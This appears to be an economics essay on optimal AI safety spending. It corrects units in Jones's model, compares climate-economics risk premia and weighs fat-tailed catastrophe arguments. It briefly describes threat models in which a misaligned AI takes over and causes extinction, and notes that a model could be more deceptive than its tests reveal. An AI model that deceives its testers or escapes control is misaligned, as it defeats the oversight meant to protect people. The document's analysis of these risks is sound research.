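With consistent units, the spending percentages Jones reports are right for risks ten times as large as the ones he pairs them with. A risk of 5% justifies spending the 8.3% of GDP that he reports for 0.5%, and a risk of 10% justifies the 15.8% that he reports for 1%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and at 2.6% the model recommends spending 1% of GDP. At a risk of 1%, the model recommends spending only if a life is worth at least about $24 million.

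With Jones's ranges and consistent units, the simulation also changes: the best level of spending is zero in roughly 85% of runs instead of a third. A planner who has to choose in advance would also spend nothing, since the first dollar buys about 50 cents of protection on average. If the risk can be as high as 10%, and averages 5%, the same planner would spend about 4% of GDP a year. That is still a very large amount, but far below the 20.7% average that Jones reports for this case.

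These results make the risk estimate much more important. Jones calls his range relatively conservative, and the survey he cites gave a median of 5% or 10%. In his original model, it hardly matters which number is right, because they all justify heavy spending. With consistent units, a 1% risk justifies no spending, but a 5% risk justifies more than the United States currently spends on defence.

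The survey isn't strong enough evidence to settle this. Its questions were not about the next ten years, so a researcher who answered 5% may think most of the danger comes later. Lashkari also lists biases that could affect the answers, such as sensitivity to framing. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. However, the model covers only extinction. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment or extreme concentration of power, and preventing those would add to the benefits of safety spending.

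### How much risk to accept

Jones's spending model assumes that society will develop advanced AI whatever happens. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), Jones asks whether society should continue developing it at all, given that AI could make everyone richer or kill everyone.

In the simplest version, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as society uses the technology, and each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. Lashkari sets out the rule for when to stop. Society should continue until

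u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ

Society should stop once the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, reaches the growth that society gets per unit of risk. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Lashkari puts the current value at about six times a year's consumption.

How soon a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With the more risk-averse utility function in Jones's spending model, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes less than five years and carries a total risk of about 4%. Extra consumption loses value faster under this function, so people become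 unwilling to risk their lives for it sooner.

Jones's August slides describe a variant in which the risk comes all at once. With logarithmic utility, people would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. With greater risk aversion, this cutoff falls to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because people then compare dying from AI with dying from cancer or heart disease. The cutoff therefore depends heavily on assumptions unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

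In these calculations, unlike in Jones's spending model, society can reduce the risk from AI only by using less of it. Lashkari doubts that decisions about safety spending can be separated from decisions about how much AI to use, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A delay, for example, is both a form of safety spending and a decision to use less AI for a while. A planner who chooses a delay should count the growth that society loses. Jones's spending model leaves out this loss because it treats income as fixed.

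In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare a future in which a well-aligned AI automates the economy with several in which a misaligned AI takes over. After a takeover, extinction may follow immediately, or later through a random event or after the AI acquires a new capability. With a well-aligned AI, economic growth could approach 20–30% a year, the historical rate of improvement in computing hardware.

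Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, even if it were unlikely. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology. The exception is when utility can grow without limit as people get richer. The good future may then be valuable enough to justify the gamble, as in Jones's logarithmic case, but the planner would still pay a lot to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner consider their estimate of the danger conservative because it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

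Calibrated models of AI risk imply that current investment in safety is alarmingly low. In Jones's baseline, society would pay 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk. But once the units are consistent, it should spend nothing, because the available safety work achieves too little for its price. The right level of spending therefore depends on both willingness to pay and what a dollar of safety work achieves, and in calibrated models the second is mostly an assumption.

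The same caution applies to Jones's comparison with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones notes there is little reason to think the 4% was optimal. In an earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow, people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Staying at home affected infections fairly directly, but nobody has shown how a comparable sacrifice would affect extinction risk from AI.

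### What a programme would have to achieve

Researchers who don't know how effective safety work is can still calculate how effective it needs to be. RAND, a US research organisation, took this approach in an October 2025 report, which explores what must be true for the benefits of different measures against AI risk to justify their costs.

If the United States, with 340 million people and a value of $10 million per life, spent $10 billion on a safety programme, the programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 3 in a million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the chance by only about 1 in a million, because $10 billion is only around 0.03% of a year's GDP. The programme would save lives worth about $4 billion on average, which is less than it cost.

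A $10 billion programme would pass a cost-benefit test if it were three times as effective as Jones assumes, or if the risk were 5% instead of 1%. The first possibility doesn't seem far-fetched. In Jones's risk function, the first dollars are only somewhat more productive than later ones, so spending $10 billion reduces risk by little more than its proportional share of the reduction from spending a year's GDP. If a small field can start with its best projects, its first $10 billion might achieve much more. The corrected model is therefore weak evidence against a modest programme, even though it removes the support for spending 15.8% of GDP at a 1% risk.

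A planner could also question the $10 million. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) compares it with what governments pay to stop asteroids. She estimates that US planetary defence lowered the chance of a collision devastating the country by about 12 in a million over ten years, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. That is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the age-adjusted $7.5 million in Jones's model. If the government valued protection from AI at the asteroid rate, the $10 billion programme would have to lower the risk by about 39 in a million to justify its cost.

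The low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that people care less about extinction than about ordinary deaths. Chevalier suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the work to each other because a successful deflection protects everyone. In one survey she cites, only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Her calculation is good evidence of what governments will pay for, but much weaker evidence of what they should.

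Counting future generations would raise the benefit, but Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes even without them. They reject basing policy on the interests of all possible future people, because that would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. The cost-benefit case for any particular AI programme still depends on the size of the risk and how much of it the programme removes.

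### What society actually spends

There is little evidence on actual AI safety spending beyond Growiec and Prettner's figure of close to 0% of GDP. Jones's July slides list the amount as an open question. The title of an October 2025 forum post claims that *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), meaning that the right amount is more than a thousand times current spending. If the right amount were 1% of US GDP, that claim would put current spending below about $310 million a year. One reader objected that such a comparison needs an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes.

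Government spending appears to have moved against these recommendations. Chevalier reports that, as of September 2025, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. The United States spent roughly $300 million on planetary defence in 2025.

Even the smallest of the models' recommendations is large compared with these numbers. Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari says total US investment in AI was about 1% of GDP at the time of his talk, and he puts US spending on climate change at between 0.6% and 1.2%. Spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety would thus have cost about sixteen times what the country was investing in AI.

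However, research budgets exclude the costs of delay and computing power. For example, the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would not appear in a total of research grants and government programmes.

In his August slides, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. With consistent units and his baseline effectiveness, one year of that spending would prevent expected losses of about $38 billion at a 1% risk and $190 billion at a 5% risk.

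## Which climate-economics results carry over to AI

Jones's model covers only extinction. Climate economists have modeled damages of many possible sizes and estimated how much uncertainty about those damages should add to the value of prevention. Their estimates range from no increase to more than a tripling, so anyone who applies one of their results to AI needs to know its assumptions.

These models calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more ton of emissions does over all future years, converted into today's money. A government should pay for any emissions cut that costs less per ton than this, so the best carbon price equals the social cost of carbon. In the planner's problem, the corresponding quantity is the benefit of another dollar of safety spending. The risk premium is the amount that uncertainty adds to the social cost of carbon.

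### When average damages are enough

In 2014 Golosov, Hassler, Krusell and Tsyvinski published a model in which the risk premium is zero. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, and each ton of carbon destroys a fixed share θ of output, regardless of how much carbon is already in the air. If society consumes C, the ton costs it about θC. An extra dollar adds 1/C to wellbeing, so the loss of wellbeing is θC × 1/C = θ, whatever C is. A richer society loses more dollars to warming, but each dollar matters proportionally less to it. To set the carbon tax, the planner needs only the average of θ, along with today's output, society's impatience and the speed at which carbon leaves the air.

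In *Uncertainty in the Analytic Climate Economy*, Traeger (2021) attributes this certainty equivalence to two of the model's assumptions. The model leaves out the nonlinear parts of the climate system, and it sets risk aversion at the level implied by logarithmic utility, which is below almost every estimate. Traeger's own model changes both assumptions, and uncertainty then adds about 50% to the carbon price. The result is very sensitive to the rate at which society discounts the future merely for being later. Cutting that rate from 1.4% to 0.7% a year raises the price from almost $150 to more than $600 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the risk premium makes up nearly three quarters of the higher price.

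Golosov and colleagues' result should hold for some AI harms. If AI-assisted fraud costs a small share of consumption, and that share doesn't depend on the size of the economy, a planner with logarithmic utility can plan using the average share. The result fails for an attack that could destroy half the economy, because the damage itself would change how much an extra dollar is worth to people.

### How much uncertainty adds to the carbon price

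Many other estimates come from versions of DICE. In the 2013 version, warming of 1°C costs 0.266% of world output and damage rises with the square of the warming, so 3°C costs nine times as much, or about 2.4%.

Crost and Traeger made this damage function uncertain in 2014 and compared the optimal policy with that of a planner who used average damages. Uncertainty about the level of damages at a given temperature could raise optimal emissions slightly, but uncertainty about how steeply damages rise with temperature called for substantially larger emissions cuts. Traeger later described the effect of damage uncertainty in that model as minor because the shocks don't last, so one year's damages don't help the planner predict the next year's.

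Rudik (2020) let the planner learn about an unknown damage function. Each surprise changes the planner's damage estimate for every later year, and Traeger reports that this persistence was crucial for generating a risk premium. Uncertainty about an AI model seems to persist in the same way. If a model is more deceptive than its tests suggest, every copy will be more deceptive every day until someone notices.

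The best-known source of climate uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, gave the planner in the DICE model a probability distribution for it, with an average of 3°C and a standard deviation of about 1.7°C. This planner sets a carbon tax about 25% higher and emits 15% less than a planner who takes 3°C as certain.

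In *Pricing Climate Risk*, Jensen and Traeger find almost the same premium, 26%, or $15.80 per ton of carbon. Random temperature fluctuations account for only about 24 cents of that. The premium rises to 35% with a damage estimate about four times as high as DICE's, and to 76% if damages rise with the cube of the temperature instead of the square.

The cubic case is a reason for caution about quoting 25% as "the" effect of uncertainty. Jensen and Traeger scaled the cubic curve to give the same damage as the quadratic one at 2.5°C, the main point Nordhaus used to calibrate damages in his DICE model. Evidence about damages at 2.5°C therefore fits both curves equally well, yet the premium on one is three times that on the other. Traeger also notes that Rudik and Lemoine found a substantially lower premium in the full version of DICE.

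### What the premium consists of

Jensen and Traeger's formula shows where the premium comes from. For damage in a given future year, uncertainty about climate sensitivity s raises the value of preventing it by a proportion of roughly

[Var(s) / (2·E[s]²)] · X

where

X = RRA·κ(2 + Prud·κ + 3·Dam₂·ε) + Dam₂·ε(2 + Dam₃·ε)

The fraction in front measures how uncertain s is. RRA is relative risk aversion, the percentage fall in the value of an extra dollar when consumption rises by 1%. Prud is the corresponding measure of prudence. For Jones's utility function, RRA is 2 and Prud is 3. Dam₂ and Dam₃ describe the curvature of damages, as before. If s turns out 1% higher, the temperature rises by ε% and consumption falls by κ%.

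The formula has five terms:

- **Risk aversion, 2·RRA·κ.** If the climate is more sensitive than expected, each ton causes more warming and society is also poorer. The extra damage comes when a dollar is worth more.
- **Prudence, RRA·Prud·κ².** Cutting emissions is a way of saving for a riskier future.
- **Risk aversion together with curvature, 3·RRA·Dam₂·κ·ε.** Convex damages turn uncertainty about warming into an expected loss, which hurts more when consumption is low.
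- **Curvature, 2·Dam₂·ε.** It comes from the double effect of s, on total warming and on the warming from each further ton. Only this term and the next remain for a risk-neutral planner.
- **Change in curvature, Dam₂·Dam₃·ε².** It is zero for quadratic damages, positive for cubic ones and negative if damages level off.

We apply the formula to a year with 3°C of warming, using DICE's damages, Jones's utility function and Jensen and Traeger's distribution for s. If the temperature rises in proportion to s, then ε is 1, κ is about 0.05 and the premium is 42%. Curvature alone contributes 33 percentage points, its combination with risk aversion 5, risk aversion alone 3 and prudence about 0.2.

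This calculation leaves out how later governments would respond. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive, they will cut emissions faster, so the temperature will rise less than in proportion to s. If ε falls from 1 to 0.6, for example, the premium falls from 42% to 24%. In Jensen and Traeger's full calculation, leaving out later policy would overstate the premium by about a fifth with quadratic damages ($19 instead of $15.80) and by almost half with cubic damages.

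The shape of the damage function matters much more than attitudes to risk, as climate economists have concluded from results like these, but only when damages are moderate. Prudence and risk aversion contribute little in DICE because 3°C of warming costs 2.4% of output, which keeps κ small. If the expected AI damage were 30% of consumption and, as in DICE, rose with the square of its cause, κ would be about 0.86. Curvature would then account for only 13% of the premium, and the three terms that involve risk aversion would account for the rest.

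The formula would also be unreliable in that case because it is an approximation for small risks and uses only the average and variance of s. If the relative uncertainty were the same as for climate sensitivity, a loss of 75% would be only one standard deviation from the average. The formula can help explain why uncertainty matters for a large AI disaster, but it can't give a usable estimate of the premium.

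### Uncertain growth and a falling carbon price

Future income is uncertain too, and it affects how much society should pay now to prevent later damage. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg (2021), in *The Risk-Adjusted Carbon Price*, derive an approximate formula for the carbon price that covers uncertainty about growth, warming and damages. In the simplest case, where damages are proportional to output, the planner discounts them at the rate

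r = ρ + (γ − 1)(g − ½γσ²)

Here ρ is impatience, γ is relative risk aversion, g is average growth and σ is the volatility of growth. The rate already allows for damages growing with the economy. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1, so the second term disappears and growth doesn't affect the rate, as in the model of Golosov and colleagues.

If γ is above 1, more volatile growth lowers the discount rate and raises the carbon price. Prudence lowers the rate by ½γ(1 + γ)σ², but damages proportional to output raise it by γσ², because they are largest when people are rich and a given loss hurts them less. When γ is 2, the two effects together lower the rate by σ². That is 1.4 percentage points a year if growth is as volatile as the stock market (12%), but only 0.02 points if it is as volatile as world GDP has been (1.5%).

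The carbon price depends heavily on the volatility assumed. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's earlier working paper, *The risk-adjusted carbon price* (2019), calculates a price of $11.50 per ton of carbon dioxide without uncertainty, $14.60 with GDP volatility and $39.80 with stock-market volatility. Their model makes asset returns and GDP equally volatile, which they consider its most important drawback. Past GDP volatility is probably the worse guide for AI, because growth could stay near 2% a year or reach the 20–30% that Growiec and Prettner consider possible, a far wider range than in the historical record.

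In most climate models, the optimal carbon price rises over time. *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) presents a model, EZ-Climate, in which the price starts high, usually rises briefly and then falls. The planner chooses how far to cut emissions in 2015, 2030, 2060 and at a few later dates up to 2300, and learns more at each date about how fragile the climate is.

The "EZ" stands for Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate dislike of risk from dislike of unequal consumption over time. The latter makes a planner reluctant to spend now for the benefit of a richer future. An ordinary utility function links the two, so greater risk aversion also means heavier discounting, and the early carbon price in this model falls to near zero, whereas with Epstein–Zin preferences greater risk aversion raises the price.

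Daniel and colleagues attribute the fall to the declining insurance value of cutting emissions as the uncertainty resolves, and to technical progress that makes the cuts cheaper. However, neither Jensen and Traeger nor Traeger alone could reproduce the falling path in a more detailed model with yearly decisions and no final date. Daniel and colleagues found that moving their final date changed little, so the disagreement is unresolved.

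A falling path of safety spending seems more plausible for one AI model than for the whole industry. A developer learns about a model from testing and early use, so the insurance value of further work on it may decline. But the next, more capable model brings new uncertainty, so total safety spending could rise from year to year even if spending on each model falls.

Delay is also costly in EZ-Climate. Waiting five years to start cutting emissions is as bad as losing 11% of consumption in each of those years, and waiting ten years is as bad as losing 23%. These figures don't count against delaying an AI release, because they measure the cost of postponing prevention, and delaying a release is itself a form of prevention.

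### Whether harm comes in rich or poor futures

Let C be future consumption and D the damage that one more dollar of prevention would avoid. The expected benefit of that dollar is

E[u′(C)D] = E[u′(C)]·E[D] + Cov(u′(C), D)

The first term is average damage multiplied by the average value of a dollar. The covariance is positive if damage tends to come when people are poor, because a dollar is then worth more to them, and negative if it tends to come when they are rich. Daniel and colleagues split the carbon price in the same way and call the covariance part the risk premium.

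In an invented example, society is equally likely to consume 1 or 3 in the future, and an extra dollar is worth 1/C², as with Jones's utility function. Another dollar of prevention avoids 0.2 of damage on average. The benefit depends on which future the damage falls in:

| Where the damage falls | Damage avoided if C = 1 | Damage avoided if C = 3 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the poor future | 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 |
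| Equally in both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| In proportion to consumption | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.067 |
| Only in the rich future | 0 | 0.4 | 0.022 |

Preventing harm that comes only in the poor future is worth nine times as much as preventing harm that comes only in the rich one, even though the average damage is the same. A planner who knew the average damage exactly could still misjudge the value of preventing it by a factor of nine.

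Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) introduced the "climate beta" to measure this relationship. It is the percentage by which the benefit of cutting emissions rises when consumption is 1% higher, so it is 0 in the second row of the table and 1 in the third. They ran DICE with many combinations of random inputs and found that the beta is positive. Faster technical progress makes people richer but also increases production, emissions and warming. According to van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, the beta is close to 1 if damages are proportional to output, and closer to 0 if they don't depend on output.

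A positive beta lowers the risk premium but doesn't necessarily lower the carbon price, because damages that grow with the economy are also larger on average. The table leaves out this effect by fixing the average at 0.2. When Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg reduce the beta from 1 to 0.8 at stock-market volatility, the price rises from $39.80 to $122.90, because society loses some of the natural insurance of having larger damages in richer futures. With GDP volatility and a more patient planner, the same reduction lowers the price from $34.10 to $25.30, because damages grow more slowly.

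The argument for a positive beta may be even stronger for AI. A system that can do most jobs could make people much richer, and the same abilities would let it do more harm. If AI remains too weak to do much damage, it will probably also add little to growth. A planner who expects the worst AI harms in these rich futures should therefore value preventing economic losses less than average damages suggest. Even without uncertainty, ten years of 10% growth would make a dollar saved at the end worth only about 15 cents today under Jones's utility function.

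There are exceptions. AI could help criminals break into computers before it raises anyone's income. Average consumption could also triple while the people who suffer the harm remain poor.

The biggest exception is a disaster that makes a rich society poor, because wealth lowers the value of preventing a loss only if people are still rich after the loss. If a society's consumption falls by 80%, from 3 to 0.6, another dollar is worth 25 times as much to it as before the disaster.

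### Why lost lives are different

For lost lives, the effect of wealth reverses. If we set today's consumption at 1, Jones's utility function gives a year of life the value

u(C) = 7 − 1/C

The constant 7 makes a year of life worth six times a year's consumption today, the figure Lashkari uses. Losing a year of life lowers wellbeing by 6 units in the poor future, where C is 1, and by 6.67 in the rich one, where C is 3. Preventing a death is therefore worth about 11% more in the rich future, while saving a dollar is worth a ninth as much.

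The difference looks much larger when measured in consumption. People in the rich future would pay 60 units of consumption for a year of life, compared with 6 in the poor future. But each unit is worth only a ninth as much to people in the rich future, so their 60 units are equivalent to about 6.67 in the poor future.

This makes it easy to overvalue safety spending by averaging dollar values. The dollar values in the two futures, 6 and 60, average 33, and the average value of a dollar is 0.56. Multiplying these averages gives 18.3, almost three times the correct average of 6.3. The difference comes from the negative covariance between the dollar values and the value of a dollar, so a planner who values lives in future dollars has to include it.

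The reversal is small. Under this function, the value of a year of life never exceeds 7, which is 17% above today's value, however rich people become. Logarithmic utility sets no upper limit, but tripling consumption still raises the value by only 18%. The wealth that AI may create is therefore a weak reason to spend more on preventing deaths, though it can be a strong reason to spend less on preventing economic losses.

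Many AI disasters would both reduce consumption and kill people. Suppose an accident destroys 10% of one year's consumption and also kills some people, each of whom loses 40 years of life. Without the deaths, preventing it would be worth three times as much in the poor future as in the rich one. If we ignore discounting and later growth, prevention is worth the same in both futures when the accident kills about 0.3% of the population. Above that death toll, it is worth more in the rich future. Wealth slightly raises the value of preventing extinction, so a planner shouldn't use a positive climate beta to justify spending less on prevention.

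### The conditions for borrowing a climate result

Some reasoning from climate economics applies directly to AI, including the principle that errors matter more when they persist. The size of the climate premium is much harder to transfer, because it depends on five conditions that AI often doesn't meet.

The first assumption is that damages are smooth. The formula for the premium uses the curvature of damages around their expected level, which is informative only if damages don't jump. Climate economists use separate tipping-point models for jumps. Most of the estimates above also rely on extreme outcomes being rare enough to avoid Weitzman's "dismal theorem", in which such outcomes make the value of prevention infinite.

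Climate damage builds up slowly because a year's emissions add only a little to a large stock of carbon, and the oceans delay the warming. In one calculation by van den Bremer and van der Ploeg that uses market interest rates, the carbon price is $6.60 with these delays and $15 without them. Removing the delays raises the premium for uncertain climate sensitivity from 9% to 31%, because society then faces the full uncertainty immediately instead of decades later. AI capabilities also build up over years, but a released model can do harm within days.

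Climate economists have data to calibrate their models, although the data leave plenty of disagreement. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg take their distributions for warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and their damages from a survey of published estimates. No comparable survey exists for AI damages, so a planner can't estimate the curvature terms in the formula, let alone tell a quadratic damage function from a cubic one.

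Climate economists also have estimates of what prevention costs. Daniel and colleagues fit a curve to engineering estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey. The curve implies an emissions cut of about 62% at $100 a ton. Economists dispute such estimates, especially the claim that some cuts save money. Still, the range Jones uses for the effectiveness of AI safety spending, 0 to 99%, would be far too wide for setting a carbon price.

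Finally, climate policy can change as people learn, so later policy lowers the premium in Jensen and Traeger's model. AI developers can sometimes correct problems much faster than governments can cool the planet. For example, OpenAI stopped a training run within hours of an alert in September 2026. But nobody can recall published model weights, and nobody would be left to change the policy after human extinction.

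| Condition | Does AI meet it? | What fails if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth damages | Plausibly for harms that grow with use, such as fraud; doubtful for hacking or loss of control | The formula for the premium misses jumps in damage |
| Slow accumulation | Only partly: capabilities build up over years, but harm can follow a release within days | A premium calculated with decades of delay can be too low |
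| Measured data | No | The 25% premium has no counterpart for AI, and even average damages are guesses |
| Known cost of prevention | No | A high value of prevention doesn't show how much to spend |
| Room to correct course | Yes for a model that the developer can still switch off; no for published weights or extinction | Later policy can't limit the damage, so prevention before release is worth more |

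## Extreme losses and the limits of expected value

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived the dismal theorem for a planner who has too little data to know how rare very large losses are. He writes about the climate, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so risks that might be comparably bad. If the theorem held for AI, it would seem to justify giving up almost everything for safety.

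### Fat and thin tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially in a fat tail and faster in a thin one.

Suppose a planner knows the average outcome but has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations. Such a small sample can easily understate the true spread. Allowing for this error replaces the thin-tailed normal distribution, which the planner could use if the estimate were exact, with a fat-tailed Student-t distribution.

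| Outcome worse than average by at least | Thin tail (normal) | Fat tail (Student-t) | Fat divided by thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 27 | 1.6 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 790 | 40 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 15,000 | 67,000 |

Most samples of ten contain no value more than two standard deviations below the average, so the planner learns almost nothing about the last row from them.

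### Why the value becomes infinite

Set today's consumption at 1 and future consumption at C. If relative risk aversion is η, the most that society would give up today for one more certain unit of future consumption is

βE[C^(−η)]

If the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with a known average μ and a known standard deviation s, this equals

β·exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

which is finite. With η at 2, s at 0.2 and no expected growth, uncertainty raises the value of a future unit by about 8%.

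If the planner has to estimate s from data, the distribution becomes a Student-t. When η is 2, the value of an extra dollar rises 7.4-fold each time consumption falls by another 63%. The probability of such falls shrinks only as a power of their size in logarithms. Far enough into the tail, the value of a dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value of an extra dollar is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite. Weitzman's proof covers many other distributions, and any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

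However, the infinity comes from extremely poor futures. In the ten-observation example, worse outcomes add less and less to the average until consumption falls to about 0.4% of today's level, and then they add more and more. With 100 observations, the turning point is about 10⁻²² of today's consumption, which for an average American is far less than a trillionth of a cent a year.

Weitzman avoids relying on such futures by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a floor, which makes the average finite. He derives the floor from the value of a life. He then proves that, for any fixed amount of data, the average grows without limit as that value rises. A planner can therefore never collect enough data to make the choice of floor irrelevant.

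How much this matters depends on what the planner already knows. Weitzman worries less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions, but nobody has observed how a planet responds to such a large and rapid rise in carbon dioxide. He admits his ranking of climate change above the other risks may be "little more than raw intuition". By his test, advanced AI seems closer to climate change than to asteroids, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

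### Testing the replies

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups. Some critics doubt that the theorem matters for cost-benefit analysis, others reject the fat tail, and a third group rejects the utility function. He accepts that the first two groups have a formally valid point.

*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and preferences. In an invented example, a disaster has a z⁴ chance of leaving society with less than a share z of its consumption. One disaster in 16 then destroys more than half of consumption, and one in 10,000 destroys more than 90%. On average, a dollar after a disaster is worth 4/(4 − η) times its normal value. This multiple is 2 with Jones's utility function (η = 2), 4 if η is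 3, and infinite if η is 4 or more.

So ignorance and risk aversion produce an infinite value only if the tail is also fat enough for the planner's level of risk aversion. Weitzman agrees that the theorem fails when the planner has good reason to think that total damage is limited. AI-assisted fraud is such a case, because it can reach only a small part of the economy. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that the damage from losing control of AI is limited. In a reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular form.

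Horowitz and Lange (2014) make a different objection in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*: the best total amount to spend on protection is finite, even if society would pay an infinite price for the first certain unit of future consumption.

To see why, suppose future consumption has a 99% chance of equalling today's, and a 1% chance of a disaster after which it is equally likely to be anything between zero and today's level. With Jones's level of risk aversion, the first unit society sets aside for the future is infinitely valuable. But once society has set aside an amount x that would survive the disaster, consumption can't fall below x, so the next unit has a finite value. If society gets back exactly what it sets aside, the best x is about 4.8% of consumption.

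This solution works only if society can protect some savings from the disaster. Suppose instead that the disaster would destroy the savings too, and that safety spending can only halve its probability. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, expected utility is minus infinity whether the probability is 1% or 0.5%, so the planner can't rank the two options. Expected utility would still be minus infinity if the planner spent 99% of consumption on safety, so the infinite loss doesn't justify a larger budget. This indicates that the utility function isn't suitable for this problem.

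Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, rejects the usual utility function because, combined with fat tails, it implies that society should give up close to 100% of GDP to cut emissions. He thinks it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption falls. If that value has a limit, its average is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

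The next table compares the 1% disaster with a thin-tailed risk, a 10% chance of losing exactly half of consumption. Each entry is the average value of an extra future dollar, relative to its value today, assuming that value stops rising once consumption falls to a floor.

| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | 10% chance of losing half | 1% disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 1% | 1.30 | 2.98 |
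| 0.1% | 1.30 | 20.98 |
| No floor | 1.30 | Infinite |

A thin-tailed risk can matter more, as Pindyck argues and the first row shows, but the risk in that row has ten times the average loss of the 1% disaster. A 1% chance of losing exactly half, which has the same average loss as the disaster, would give only 1.03. The planner shouldn't ignore the tail just because the average loss is finite.

The choice of floor matters more than which of these two risks is used. Weitzman gets a floor of 1% by valuing a life at about a hundred times a person's consumption, and 0.1% by valuing civilisation at a thousand times consumption. Both figures count the whole loss from death in a single period. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, as in the earlier version of Jones's utility function, the same formula gives a floor of 1/7. People would then regard a year at one-seventh of today's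 consumption as no better than death. On that assumption, the 1% disaster raises the value of a future dollar by only 12%.

Weitzman also warns against relying on simulations. In the 1% disaster, consumption falls below 1% of today's level once in 10,000 draws, so a simulation with 1,000 runs has about a one-in-ten chance of including such a case. Jones's simulation avoids this particular problem because it includes extinction as an explicit outcome in every run.

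### Extinction as the worst case

Human extinction is the worst possible outcome for consumption, so it caps the loss. If that cap is finite, the expected loss is finite too, and how probability is distributed among outcomes at least that bad doesn't affect it. The planner needs to know the probability of reaching the cap, the size of the cap, and the distribution of smaller losses.

Let λ be the value of what extinction would destroy, in years of today's consumption per person alive, and let q be the probability of extinction. With Jones's level of risk aversion and no other discounting, society would give up at most a share

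w = (qλ/T)/(1 + qλ/T)

of consumption in each of T years to remove the risk entirely. Weitzman considers a q of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, and finds that society would give up about 83% of consumption. In this formula that is the answer for a single year's payment. If society could spread the payment over ten years, it would give up at most 33% in each.

A $10 million value of life gives a λ of about 180, before any adjustment for age. Counting future generations raises λ. The table assumes ten years of payments, a constant population, and that each year of life is worth six years' consumption.

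| What extinction would destroy | λ | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining lives of people alive today | 180 | 0.002% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| All future years, discounted at 1% a year | 600 | 0.006% | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| A thousand future years, not discounted | 6,000 | 0.06% | 37.5% | 85.7% |
| A million future years, not discounted | 6 million | 37.5% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

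In the last row, society would give up more than a third of its consumption for a decade to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The planner reaches this result by counting a million years of future people equally. Unlike the similar result from the dismal theorem, this one would hold even if the risk were known exactly. Shulman and Thornley reject this equal weighting as a basis for policy. With a 1% discount rate, λ is 600 however long humanity lasts.

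These percentages are also the most that society would pay for a perfect remedy. Weitzman points out that being willing to pay close to 100% of consumption doesn't mean society should spend that much. In the version of Jones's model with consistent units, a 1% risk justifies no spending when only people alive today count. If the value of what extinction destroys is ten times higher, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. It rises to 39.5% if the value is a hundred times higher, and to about 60% if it is a thousand times higher. Spending grows slowly because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last, and society values its remaining dollars more as it becomes poorer.

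### Several catastrophes at once

An AI catastrophe is one of several that could occur, and a society that would pay a third of its income to avoid each one can't pay to avoid more than three. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that the problem starts well before society runs out of money.

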